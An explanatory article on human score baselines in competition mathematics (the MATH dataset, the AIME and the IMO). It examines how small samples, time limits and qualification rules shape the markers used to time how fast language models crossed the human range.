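# Human baselines in competition mathematics, from the MATH dataset to the AIME and the IMO, and how fast language models passed them

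## Why competition mathematics is used to time AI progress

Competition mathematics consists of contest problems for secondary-school students, who solve them under time limits using school-level methods and ingenuity. AI researchers give the same problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and compare the results with people's scores. The comparison is relevant to the old question of how long AI takes to go from matching a weak human at some skill to matching the best, and how much more computation that requires.

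Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, asked how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's level. If it takes a few days, people used to mediocre machines will get almost no notice before machines outdo every expert, but if it takes thirty years, they can watch it happen and adjust.

### A narrow human range or a wide one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, holds that the range of human intelligence is narrow. The 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end of a scale of intelligence that extends far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ only by minor genetic tweaks, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more.

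That claim is about how far apart two brains are as designs, and it doesn't cover timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) added timing in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He expects AI to take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. Then "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist who is the talk's example of a genius. Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex. In his example, if AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein on 2 January.

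In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI, came to the opposite expectation by looking at performance on tasks. It points out that on most tasks, people range from complete inability to world-champion level. One of its examples is a year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

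The group also measured how long AI took to cross the range in particular skills. Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo (a rating calculated from game results, on which 800 is a beginner), to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and overtook the highest-rated human. The starting date comes from a chart whose sources the group could not find, and the end date depends on what counts as matching the best human. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and using that as the end date gives 40 years.

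In Go, the lower end of the human range matters far more. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987, when programs already played better than beginners, to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in the world. Yet as late as September 2015 no program had beaten any professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Alexander, who once took this as support for the narrow view, counts six months between those two points. Both figures are correct because they start from different levels of human play, beginner and professional.

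Two other games fit the slow pattern. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 38 years, ending in 1994, though it calls its data somewhat unreliable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Rick Korzekwa, 2020) finds that roughly two decades passed between the first bots able to beat a new player of that video game and a win over a strong professional in 2018.

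Progress was much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs that sort photographs into categories took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from untrained to trained human level. But the untrained humans were just five people, including the researchers and a few friends, and the trained human was a single practised annotator with a 5.1% error rate. Hardly anyone sorts photographs seriously, so nobody knows how well a gifted and dedicated person would do. Programs may have crossed the range quickly partly because this annotator was well below the level a champion would reach.

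Yudkowsky's scale and these dates can both be right, because a small difference in design can produce a large difference in performance. AI Impacts notes that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the worst are far slower than the best. It adds that harmful mutations would spread out human ability whether improving on a brain is easy or hard, so the spread alone is weak evidence of how much engineering it takes to cross. Alexander accepts the point about mutations but still finds it strange that programs spend so long inside such a small region. One explanation he suggests is that a program can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average stays in the human range for years.

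Most of the slow cases are board games, and general-purpose AI could behave differently. In Grace's comparison, chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation from brain sizes suggests that human brains gain about 300 per doubling in size. About 2,000 points separate a beginner from a world champion, a gap that takes between 33 and 67 doublings at the chess programs' rate and about seven at the brain's rate. Grace calls the correlations behind the 300 figure problematic, but the arithmetic shows that the same gain in skill can require a hundredfold more computation or many billionfold more, depending on how efficiently a method turns computation into skill. The calendar time then depends on how fast computation grows.

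Estimates of how long language models take to pass through the range of human ability fall between a few moments and half a century. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and models on one scale built from many technical tests. On that scale, models passed the average human in December 2022 and the specialist with a doctorate 29 months later, in May 2025. Elite performers still scored higher than GPT-5, the strongest model in the data. The dates are approximate because the lab had only two to four scores for most groups of people.

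In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses, partly from results on a mathematics contest, that a tenfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Climbing from the median to that level would therefore take a little over four tenfold increases, or about three and a half years at the growth the post assumes, about fifteenfold a year. The post attaches "huge error bars" to its figure and says it probably overstates the speed of progress near the top of the human range.

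### What contests offer as a measuring instrument

Most of the problems in these comparisons come from the human data. The beginners are a handful of friends, the expert is a single annotator, or the early records are guesses. Mathematics contests provide better data because thousands of students enter them every year, many after long preparation, and the organisers publish score distributions or full results. Researchers can therefore see how a given score compares with the scores of people who tried hard to do well.

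The problems also have definite answers, or proofs that a trained grader can mark against a fixed scheme, so two researchers who score the same output should largely agree. The annual contests use new problems, so a model that finished training before a contest cannot have memorised its solutions. Memorisation is a constant concern with any test that has been on the internet for years.

Competition mathematics is also useful for timing AI progress because language models rose from below the human range to above expert baselines recently, in a period with good records. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) first tested large language models on contest problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, the models got between 3.0% and 6.9% right, far below the weakest person tested. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list competition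 mathematics among the areas where leading systems passed documented human expert baselines between 2023 and 2026.

Competition mathematics shares a weakness with chess. People get much better at both with practice, so the gap between a novice and a medallist reflects years of training as well as any difference in talent. The time AI takes to cross that gap describes progress in a trained skill, and it may not apply to general intelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

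### The three tests

Most of the human scores come from the MATH dataset, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| | MATH | AIME | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12,500, of which 5,000 are for testing | 15 | 6 |
| Time for contestants | none (a dataset, not a contest) | 3 hours | 4.5 hours on each of two days |
| What the solver submits | a short final answer | a whole number from 000 to 999 | a written proof, worth up to 7 points |
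| New problems | none since 2021 | every year | every year |

Hendrycks and colleagues assembled MATH from past American contests, including the AIME, and graded the problems by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. In one easy problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellow marbles and there are six ways to choose two different colours out of four. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. It does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound solution. The researchers also gave six university students 20 of the problems each, and their scores ranged from 40%, for one who disliked mathematics, to 90%.

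The AIME works the same way but is harder. The first problem on one of the 2025 papers asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* these are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49. Their sum is 70, which the contestant writes as 070. There are a thousand possible answers, so a blind guess is almost always wrong.

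IMO graders usually have to judge an argument because there is no final answer to match. The first problem of the first Olympiad, in 1959, asked for a proof that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number *n*. Any common divisor of the numerator and denominator must also divide 3(14*n* + 3) − 2(21*n* + 4), which is 1, so the fraction is in lowest terms. Present-day problems are much harder, and a full solution may run to several pages. Graders award partial marks for real progress, so a total out of 42 gives more information than a count of solved problems.

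American students qualify for the IMO through a series of contests. The first are the AMC 10 and AMC 12, multiple-choice papers of 25 questions for students up to the tenth and twelfth grades, respectively. Top scorers qualify for the AIME, and a combined AMC and AIME score decides who enters the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which, like the IMO, has six proof problems over two days. The best USAMO performers attend a training camp and take further selection tests, and the country picks its IMO team of six from among them. Each stage eliminates most of the remaining students, so even an average AIME scorer is an unusually good student.

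### From a score to a speed

A marker is a human score or cutoff that represents a level of skill, such as 40% on MATH or the lowest score that wins an IMO gold medal. A crossing is the first time a model scores at or above a marker under a stated scoring rule. The human range is the span between the novice marker and the elite marker that the researcher picks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses, once, to make a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer questions, and it grows with every extra page of reasoning and every extra attempt. Both vary so widely that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes two orders of magnitude more compute than training one with 10²³.

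The measurement then runs in this order:

1. Choose a marker for each end of the range, and note who the people were and under what conditions they worked.
2. Fix a scoring rule before looking at any model's results. A model that gets one attempt at each problem may fall short of a marker that it clears when it samples many answers and submits the most common one.
3. Date each crossing by finding the first model that reached the marker under that rule. Either the model's release or the publication of its score can serve as the date, as long as both crossings use the same one.
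4. Attach compute to each of the two models, with training and inference kept apart. Size alone misleads here. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on the trend of 2021, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% on MATH. Models got there with a minute fraction of that, because the methods improved.
5. Compare the two crossings, by subtracting the dates and dividing the compute. Suppose one model reaches the lower marker in March after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and another reaches the upper marker in September of the following year after 3 × 10²⁵. The gap is 18 months, or a factor of 30, which is about one and a half orders of magnitude.

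## Reading the human scores reported for the MATH dataset

The 40% and 90% human baselines for MATH both come from one small test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems drawn at random from the 5,000 in the test set. The students had one hour and had to do all calculations by hand. The last column of the table gives a plausible range for each student's score on the full test set, given that they answered only 20 problems.

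| Participant | Correct out of 20 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 | 65% | 41–85% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% | 46–88% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the USAMO | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Three-time IMO gold medallist | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |

Together the six got 86 of 120 answers right, or 72%. Five scored at least 65%, and the sixth scored 40%. The medallist got two answers wrong, both because of small arithmetic errors.

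### Which PhD student scored 40%

In the introduction to their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the score of approximately 40% on MATH to a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics. Where they describe the test, they mention only a university student who does not like mathematics. Both descriptions could refer to the same person, but the introduction omits that the score is based on 20 problems, of which the student solved 8.

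The version that Hendrycks and colleagues presented at a workshop earlier in 2021 is easier to misread. In its introduction, they attribute the 40% to "a computer science PhD", which sounds like someone who already has the degree, and they don't mention the person's dislike of mathematics. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably think that people with advanced technical training typically fail most of these problems.

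A much higher figure for a PhD student also appears in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on Bounded Regret, the blog of MATH co-author Jacob Steinhardt. According to summaries of the post, it gives a Berkeley PhD student about 75% and an IMO gold medallist about 90%. The 75% probably doesn't contradict the paper, because it equals 15 out of 20, the score of one of the two participants who like mathematics. Most likely at least two of the six participants were PhD students, and the paper's introduction used the lower score while the post used the higher one. This is an inference from the matching numbers, since the paper doesn't give the degree of the participant who scored 15.

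If the inference is right, two PhD students took the same test and scored 35 percentage points apart, so "PhD student" is a poor label for a human baseline on MATH. The 40% score came from one student who dislikes mathematics.

### How much 20 problems can establish

A participant's true score is the share of all 5,000 test problems they would get right under the same conditions. Their score on a sample of 20 can be far from it, because the sample may happen to include unusually many or unusually few problems they can solve.

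The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true scores that are reasonably compatible with the result. For the participant who got 8 out of 20, it runs from 19.1% to 63.9%. Someone with a true score of 19.1% would get 8 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and someone with a true score of 63.9% would get 8 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time, so true scores outside that range are hard to believe. For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%.

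The simpler formula taught in introductory courses, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable here. For 18 out of 20 it gives a range of 77% to 103%, which includes impossible scores and puts the lower limit about nine points too high.

The two intervals don't overlap, so the medallist really is better at these problems than the student who dislikes mathematics. The reported gap is 50 percentage points, but it could be as small as 4 or as large as 80 at the extremes of the intervals. The scores in the middle of the table are too close to rank people. Two people who each had an even chance of solving every problem would finish five or more problems apart about 15% of the time, so 13, 14 and 15 should count as the same result.

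When a model is compared with people, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the human score. A model that answers all 5,000 test problems and gets 40% right has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, while the human score has a margin of more than 20 points. Giving the model the same 20 problems would remove one source of error from the comparison, the chance that those problems were unusually easy or hard, but it would make the model's score as imprecise as a person's.

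The intervals also don't account for differences between people of the same type. They cover only the uncertainty from testing one particular student on 20 problems. With only one person of each type, there is no way to calculate how other students who dislike mathematics would do.

### Three minutes a problem

Twenty problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each. AIME contestants get 12 minutes a problem, and some of the harder problems in MATH come from the AIME.

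Three minutes can be tight for one of the paper's sample problems, which asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of *x*² + 2*x* = *i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to both sides gives (*x* + 1)² = 1 + *i*. The square roots of 1 + *i* have real parts ±⁴√2 · cos 22.5°, so the solutions have real parts −1 ± ⁴√2 · cos 22.5°. Their product is 1 − √2 · cos² 22.5°, which a half-angle formula simplifies to (1 − √2)/2. A student who has practised such problems can write this down in three minutes, with little time for checking, but one who has to work out the half-angle formula first will probably run over.

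The time limit therefore lowers some people's scores much more than others'. In its 2025 announcement of an IMO result, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI estimated that top humans need about one minute for a MATH problem, ten for an AIME problem and a hundred for an IMO problem. These are round numbers, but at that pace the medallist would have finished in around 20 minutes, with time left over.

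A slower student might be able to solve 16 of the 20 problems with unlimited time, taking two minutes each on eight of them and eight minutes each on the other eight. The easy ones take 16 minutes, and the remaining 44 minutes are enough for five of the harder ones. The student would then get 13 problems right and score 65%, compared with 80% on an untimed test. The score could be lower still if the student also spent time on the four problems they can't solve.

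Hendrycks and colleagues report no untimed run, so the size of the time limit's effect is unknown. They call the limit artificial and put expert performance at "theoretically 100% given enough time". Their best evidence is the medallist, who missed two of the 20 problems only through arithmetic slips and so knew how to solve them all. The medallist would presumably have caught the slips by checking. The 100% figure is still a prediction, and a test this small could not have confirmed it, because even a perfect score would have shown only that the medallist's true score was above about 83%.

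A model that reaches 90% by solving everything except the hardest tenth of the dataset has the medallist's score but lacks some of the medallist's knowledge. The scores can match because a problem is marked wrong whether the solver failed to understand it or made an arithmetic error in the last line.

### How hard the problems are

The five difficulty levels in MATH follow Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website where students prepare for contests. Within each of the seven subjects, the easiest problems are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. Prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be no harder than a level 3 precalculus problem. As a rough guide, Hendrycks and colleagues put the first few problems of an AMC 8, the contest for middle-school students, at level 1 and AIME problems at level 5.

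They also write that most of the problems can't be solved by simply applying standard school methods. Some readers who downloaded the dataset disagreed in forum discussions, saying that many of the problems, perhaps most, are routine exercises in putting numbers into a known formula, and that ordinary mathematical software can solve some of them directly. On this view, the students lost marks mainly because they had to hurry, and the range from 40% to 90% reflects speed and care more than mathematical ability.

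Even real contest papers contain routine problems. In one AMC 10 question, one person frosts a cupcake every 20 seconds and another frosts one every 30 seconds, and students must find how many the two can frost together in five minutes. The answer is 300/20 + 300/30, or 25.

The later dataset HARP gives the critics some support. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) collects 5,409 problems from the main American contests of 1950 to 2024 and grades them on six levels, using expert ratings of the contests. By comparing opening words, it identifies 790 problems that also appear in MATH. Most of the shared problems at MATH's top level are only at level 3 or 4 in HARP. The top level of MATH therefore groups moderately hard contest problems with much harder ones.

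Yue and colleagues also conclude that MATH was probably copied from an older version of Alcumus, the practice system on the AoPS site. The 790 matches are about 6% of the 12,500 problems in MATH, so most of the dataset seems to come from other contests or from practice material, although comparing opening words will miss reworded problems.

Defenders of the dataset replied to the forum criticism that if many of the problems are routine, the language models of 2021, which solved fewer than 7% of them, may have had mathematical ability that only better prompting and cleaner training data later revealed. They argued that finding this ability is a reason to expect faster progress in AI. The critics answered that solving routine exercises is a much smaller achievement than the words "competition mathematics" suggest.

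That reply concerns the models and does not answer the objection to the human scores. The six students' results fit both views to some extent. A student who dislikes mathematics missed 12 of 20 problems, which would be odd if nearly all of them were trivial, but the time limit could account for many of the 12. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing which problems each student missed, the level of each problem, and whether the student had run out of time, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe only the medallist's errors.

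### Whether 40% is a novice and 90% an elite

A novice marker should represent someone with ordinary ability and little practice, but the participant who scored 40% had been admitted to a PhD programme in computer science, which uses a good deal of mathematics. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt estimates that most humans would score below 50%. He did not measure this, and his estimate doesn't establish how many would score below 40%. But many adults haven't used algebra since school, and the questions aren't multiple choice, so scores below 40% would not be surprising.

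The 40% score is better understood as that of a technically educated adult who dislikes the subject and is working quickly. A typical adult's score is unknown and probably lower. A researcher who starts timing when a model reaches 40% has probably missed part of the human range, and will then underestimate how long models took to cross it.

Steinhardt's 2022 post approximates expert performance as 90%. This is a fair summary of how two very strong students did in an hour, but it doesn't work as a marker for the best people in the world. One of the students had been to the USAMO several times, and the other had won three gold medals at the IMO, which is far more selective. Contests easily separate people like these, but both scored 18 out of 20 on this test.

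Luck could have produced the tie. If the medallist's true score were 97% and the other student's 88%, the other student would still tie or beat the medallist about one time in five on a 20-problem test. A longer test would reduce that chance, but the problems would still be too easy for both students. When strong contestants can solve nearly every problem, their scores differ mostly because of careless mistakes.

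Model scores on MATH are similarly compressed near the top. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 90.0% and 86.5% on MATH, but 41.1% and 9.6% on the 197 hardest problems in HARP.

The 40% marker is too high to represent a novice, and 90% is too low for elite competitors. The two markers therefore span only the middle of the human range, so progress from one to the other is weaker evidence about the whole range than their labels suggest.

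### Larger human samples on other problems

Neither HARP nor Easy2Hard-Bench, another collection built from contest problems, adds new human scores on MATH. The human contribution to HARP was labeling. One of its authors, who had a perfect AMC 10 score and had qualified for the olympiad exams at school, sorted the problems by subject.

Researchers have run bigger tests of people on other mathematics problems. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) tested 35 Ukrainian school pupils and undergraduates, aged 13 to 18, on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. All had some experience of competitions. The researchers divided them into five groups of seven with similar average ages and gave each group a different pack of 25 problems, so seven people attempted each of the 125 problem statements. Blank answers counted as wrong. The researchers used the top five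 people in each group to represent human experts and compared them with the best model.

This design solves one problem with the MATH test, because no result depends on a single person. But its definition of an expert is weak. Dropping two of the seven people after seeing the scores raises the human average without showing that the other five are experts by any outside standard. The medallist in the MATH test at least had a qualification that didn't depend on the 20 problems.

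Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, chose its participants more selectively. For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, it tested people on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take specialists many hours. It admitted only people with exceptional mathematical ability, such as PhD holders and undergraduates with very strong contest records. They worked in eight teams of four or five, each with at least one specialist in any given field. Epoch AI still thought specialists were underrepresented, and it noted that most participants came from the Boston area. The resulting score is for teams, so it can't be compared with the score of one student working alone.

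The contests themselves are the largest source of human data on problems like those in MATH. Organisers publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses those percentages to rate the difficulty of 3,975 problems from the AMC, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the average rating is 0.437. The cupcake question is near the bottom at 0.134, and an AMC 12 question about the area of a polygon formed where a circle meets an ellipse is rated 0.262. According to the paper, a large portion of MATH consists of easier problems, and only a small proportion of MATH also appears in the Easy2Hard-Bench collection.

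It is tempting to take the shared problems, look up how many contestants solved each one, and use the average as a better human score for MATH. The first difficulty is that AMC questions are multiple choice and the versions in MATH are not. Ding and colleagues use a formula that shows how much this can matter. The chance that a student of ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *b* is

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)),

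where *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. When the student's ability equals the problem's difficulty, the fraction is half of 1 − *c*. With five options to guess from, *c* is 0.2 and the student has a 60% chance. Without options, *c* is close to zero and the chance falls to 50%. On a problem far beyond the student's ability the figures are 20% and almost nothing.

Answer options can help with more than guessing, because a solver whose answer isn't listed knows to try again. Yue and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro got 64.2% of a set of problems right without options and about 80% with them. Random guessing on the problems it couldn't solve would have added only about 7 points, a fifth of the remaining 35.8%. If students benefit similarly, AMC results will overstate how well they would do on MATH.

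The other difficulty is that each contest has a different group of entrants. Students who sit the AIME have already done well on the AMC, so a problem that 30% of AIME contestants solve is much harder than one that 30% of AMC contestants solve. Averaging solve rates across the two contests would mix two populations.

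## Converting an AIME score into a percentile

Only students who did well on the AMC sit the AIME, so converting an AIME score into a percentile takes two steps. The first is to find the share of AIME entrants who did at least as well, and the second is to relate those entrants to the larger group they came from. Good data exist for the first step, but the second depends heavily on assumptions.

### Who gets to sit the AIME

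The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs both contests. It invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and at least the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers to the AIME, and sets the exact cutoffs each year according to the difficulty of the papers. A few more students qualify through a proof contest, the USA Mathematical Talent Search.

In practice, MAA invites many more than the top 5% of AMC 12 students to the AIME. People often leave out the words "at least", as Vals AI, a company that tests language models, does when it describes the AIME as a contest for students in the top 5%. MAA gives separate awards to the top 5% on each paper (Distinction) and the top 1% (Honor Roll of Distinction). Areteem, a mathematics education company, lists all the thresholds for the 2025–26 cycle, and Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released* has the same figures. The A and B papers are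 two versions of each contest, held on different dates, and the maximum score is 150.

| Paper | AIME cutoff | Distinction (top 5%) | Honor Roll of Distinction (top 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10A | 105 | 112.5 | 136.5 |
| AMC 10B | 99 | 105 | 133.5 |
| AMC 12A | 96 | 127.5 | 150 |
| AMC 12B | 100.5 | 127.5 | 145.5 |

On the AMC 12A, the AIME cutoff was 31.5 points below the top 5% cutoff. A correct answer earns 6 points, so a student could fall five questions short of the top 5% and still qualify. In recent years, roughly 13–15% of AMC 12 entrants and 6–8% of AMC 10 entrants have qualified.

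The "top 5%" label was more accurate before 2020. That year MAA introduced Distinction and set the AIME cutoff below it on all four papers. MAA told Areteem that it had to lower the cutoffs because it had decided to invite more students. On the AMC 12A, the AIME cutoff was 13.5 points below Distinction in 2020 and 25.5 points below it in 2024.

The number of students behind these percentages is less certain. MAA puts the total at about 300,000 a year, but that covers all its AMC contests, including the AMC 8 for younger pupils. Older statistics count each paper separately. MAA counted 83,728 entrants on the AMC 12A and 44,303 on the AMC 12B in 2005, and its *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results* gives 70,919 for that paper. Adding the A and B counts would include some students twice, because a student may sit one paper on each date.

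MAA announced plans to invite about 600 students to the 2026 olympiads, the USAMO and its junior version, the USAJMO. According to MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026), those invited were approximately the top 11% of AIME participants, which implies a total of about 5,500 participants (600 / 0.11).

### How AIME scores are distributed

An AIME score is a whole number from 0 to 15, with one point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones. Until 2026 there were two papers a year, and students who could not sit AIME I could take AIME II instead.

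| Year | AIME I mean | AIME I median | AIME II mean | AIME II median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6.26 | 6 | 6.55 | 6 |
| 2025 | 6.16 | 6 | 6.24 | 6 |
| 2024 | 5.89 | 5 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2023 | 4.28 | 4 | 4.40 | 4 |
| 2022 | 4.82 | 4 | 4.40 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5.44 | 5 | 5.42 | 5 |
| 2020 | 5.70 | 6 | 6.13 | 6 |
| 2019 | 5.88 | 6 | 6.47 | 6 |
| 2018 | 5.09 | 5 | 5.48 | 5 |

Recent figures for the top of the distribution are scarcer. Pengi AI's *Math Competition Performance 2022-2023 Roundup* (2022), an evidently misdated article that a tutoring company reposted, gives 2023 cutoffs of 6 for the top quarter of entrants, 11 for the top 2.5% and 13 for the top 1%. Its mean of 4.28 and median of 4 match the 2023 AIME I, so the cutoffs probably describe that exam too, but they come from a vendor, not the MAA.

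*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on new contests, puts the top 1% of human entrants in 2025 at 84.4%, or about 12.7 problems out of 15. Nobody can score 12.7, so the figure must be some kind of average, perhaps across the two exam papers.

The 2010 results are old but much more complete, because MAA published the number of students at every score. The percentages below are the share of entrants who got each score or higher.

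| Score | AIME I (3,618 students) | AIME II (2,904 students) | Both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.6% | 76.3% | 61.5% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 53.5% | 39.4% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

A student with 6 points was in the top 30% on AIME I but only about average on AIME II. The medians were 3 and 6, so the pooled median of 4 describes neither group well. AIME II may have been easier, or the students who took it may have been stronger. The score counts don't show which, so it is safest to convert each score with the distribution for its own paper. The two papers have been much closer since 2021, with means less than half a point apart.

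Differences between years are now the bigger problem. A score of 6 out of 15 put a student in the top quarter in 2023 but at the median in 2025 and 2026. "The average AIME contestant" could therefore mean someone who scored 4 or someone who scored 6, depending on the year.

Balunovic and colleagues use percentiles to correct for this. They treat 9 points in one year and 10 in another as equivalent if both scores fall at the same human percentile. They found that many models reached a higher percentile on the 2024 exams than on the 2025 exams, which suggests that the models had seen the 2024 problems in training. The correction assumes that the two years' entrants were equally able, which nobody has established.

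### Worked example: 13 out of 15

According to the vendor's figures, 13 points was the threshold for the top 1% in 2023. In 2010, 99 of the 6,528 entrants (1.5%) scored 13 or more, with shares of 1.1% and 2.0% on the two exam papers. The 2025 figure of 12.7 would put 13 near or just inside the top 1%. This is a little surprising because the average score was about two points higher in 2025 than in 2023, so one would expect more students at the top as well. Overall, a score of 13 out of 15 puts a contestant in roughly the top 1–2% of AIME entrants.

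Many students share each score, so converting "top 1.5%" into a percentile requires deciding whether to count ties. The 2010 contestants with 13 points are at the 98.5th percentile if ties are excluded and the 99.6th if they are included. The choice matters far more in the middle of the distribution, where a score of 4 beat 38.5% of entrants and matched or beat 50.2%. Stating the share of entrants who scored at least as high avoids the ambiguity and fits the definition of a crossing, which counts a model that equals the marker.

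The second step moves from AIME entrants to everyone who took the AMC 12. Let *q* be the share of AMC 12 entrants who go on to sit the AIME, *p* the share of those who score 13 or more, and *r* the share of the remaining students who would have scored 13 or more if MAA had let them try. The share of all AMC 12 entrants at that level is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

With *q* = 14%, *p* = 1% and *r* = 0, the result is 0.14%, or about one AMC 12 entrant in 700. With *p* = 2%, it is 0.28%, or about one in 360. Taking the "top 5%" label literally would mean using *q* = 5%, which with *p* = 1% gives 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and makes the score look nearly three times as rare as the first estimate.

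The calculation makes three assumptions about the students:

- Everyone who qualifies sits the AIME. If some stay away, *q* is below 14%.
- Qualifiers from the AMC 12 do about as well as those from the AMC 10. The 2010 data support this roughly, since 1.3% of entrants in the eleventh and twelfth grades scored 13 or more, against 1.2% of younger ones.
- No student below the cutoff would have scored 13, so *r* is zero.

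The last assumption is the weakest, because AMC scores predict AIME scores only loosely. In MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants*, nine students had perfect AMC scores, and their AIME scores ranged from 2 to 13. Of the 3,610 students with AMC scores below 100, 16 (0.44%) scored 13 or more on the AIME, compared with 2.8% of the students with higher AMC scores.

Students just below the cutoff are probably not very different from those just above it, so some of them would also have reached 13. Even a small fraction would change the answer, because the uninvited group is about six times as large as the invited one. If just one in a thousand uninvited students could reach 13, the share of AMC 12 entrants at that level would rise from 0.14% to about 0.23%. A cautious estimate is that between one in 300 and one in 1,000 AMC 12 entrants could reach 13 out of 15.

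Extending the percentile to all teenagers or all adults would require another value of *r*, for people who never entered a contest, and no contest can provide it. Few of these people would score 13, but dividing the number of high scorers by the whole population assumes that none would, which exaggerates how rare the skill is.

### Qualifying for the USAMO

Qualifying for the USAMO is a higher marker than the average AIME score. Entry depends on a combined AMC and AIME score that MAA calls an index. MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) gives that year's formula as the AMC 12 score plus 10 times the AIME score. MAA changed the multiplier to 20 for 2026. The USAJMO uses the same formula with the AMC 10 score.

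Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* lists four USAMO thresholds for 2025. Students who took the AMC 12A needed an index of 237 with AIME I or 242 with AIME II. Those who took the AMC 12B needed 249.5 with AIME I or 251.5 with AIME II.

With a USAMO threshold of 237, a student with a perfect 150 on the AMC 12A needed a 9 on the AIME, because 150 + 90 is 240. A student with 127.5 needed an 11. A student who had only just qualified for the AIME, with 85.5, could not reach the USAMO, since a perfect 15 would have brought the index to only 235.5. The AIME score needed for the USAMO therefore depended on the AMC score, so researchers who test a model only on the AIME can't say whether it would have qualified unless they also assume an AMC score.

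The new formula gives the AIME more weight. An AIME problem used to be worth as much as one and two-thirds AMC questions, and in 2026 it was worth three and a third. The maximum index also rose from 300 to 450, so thresholds from before and after the change are not comparable. The old formula still appears in some places, including the MAA policies page. *Losing Meaning*, an article in Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle, also gives the old formula, but mentions two students with an index of 378, which is possible only under the new one.

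The MAA did not publish its olympiad qualifying thresholds for 2026. The best substitute is the share it announced, about the top 11% of AIME participants, although this covers both olympiads and depends partly on AMC scores. In the 2010 distribution, the top 10% of AIME scores began at 10 points.

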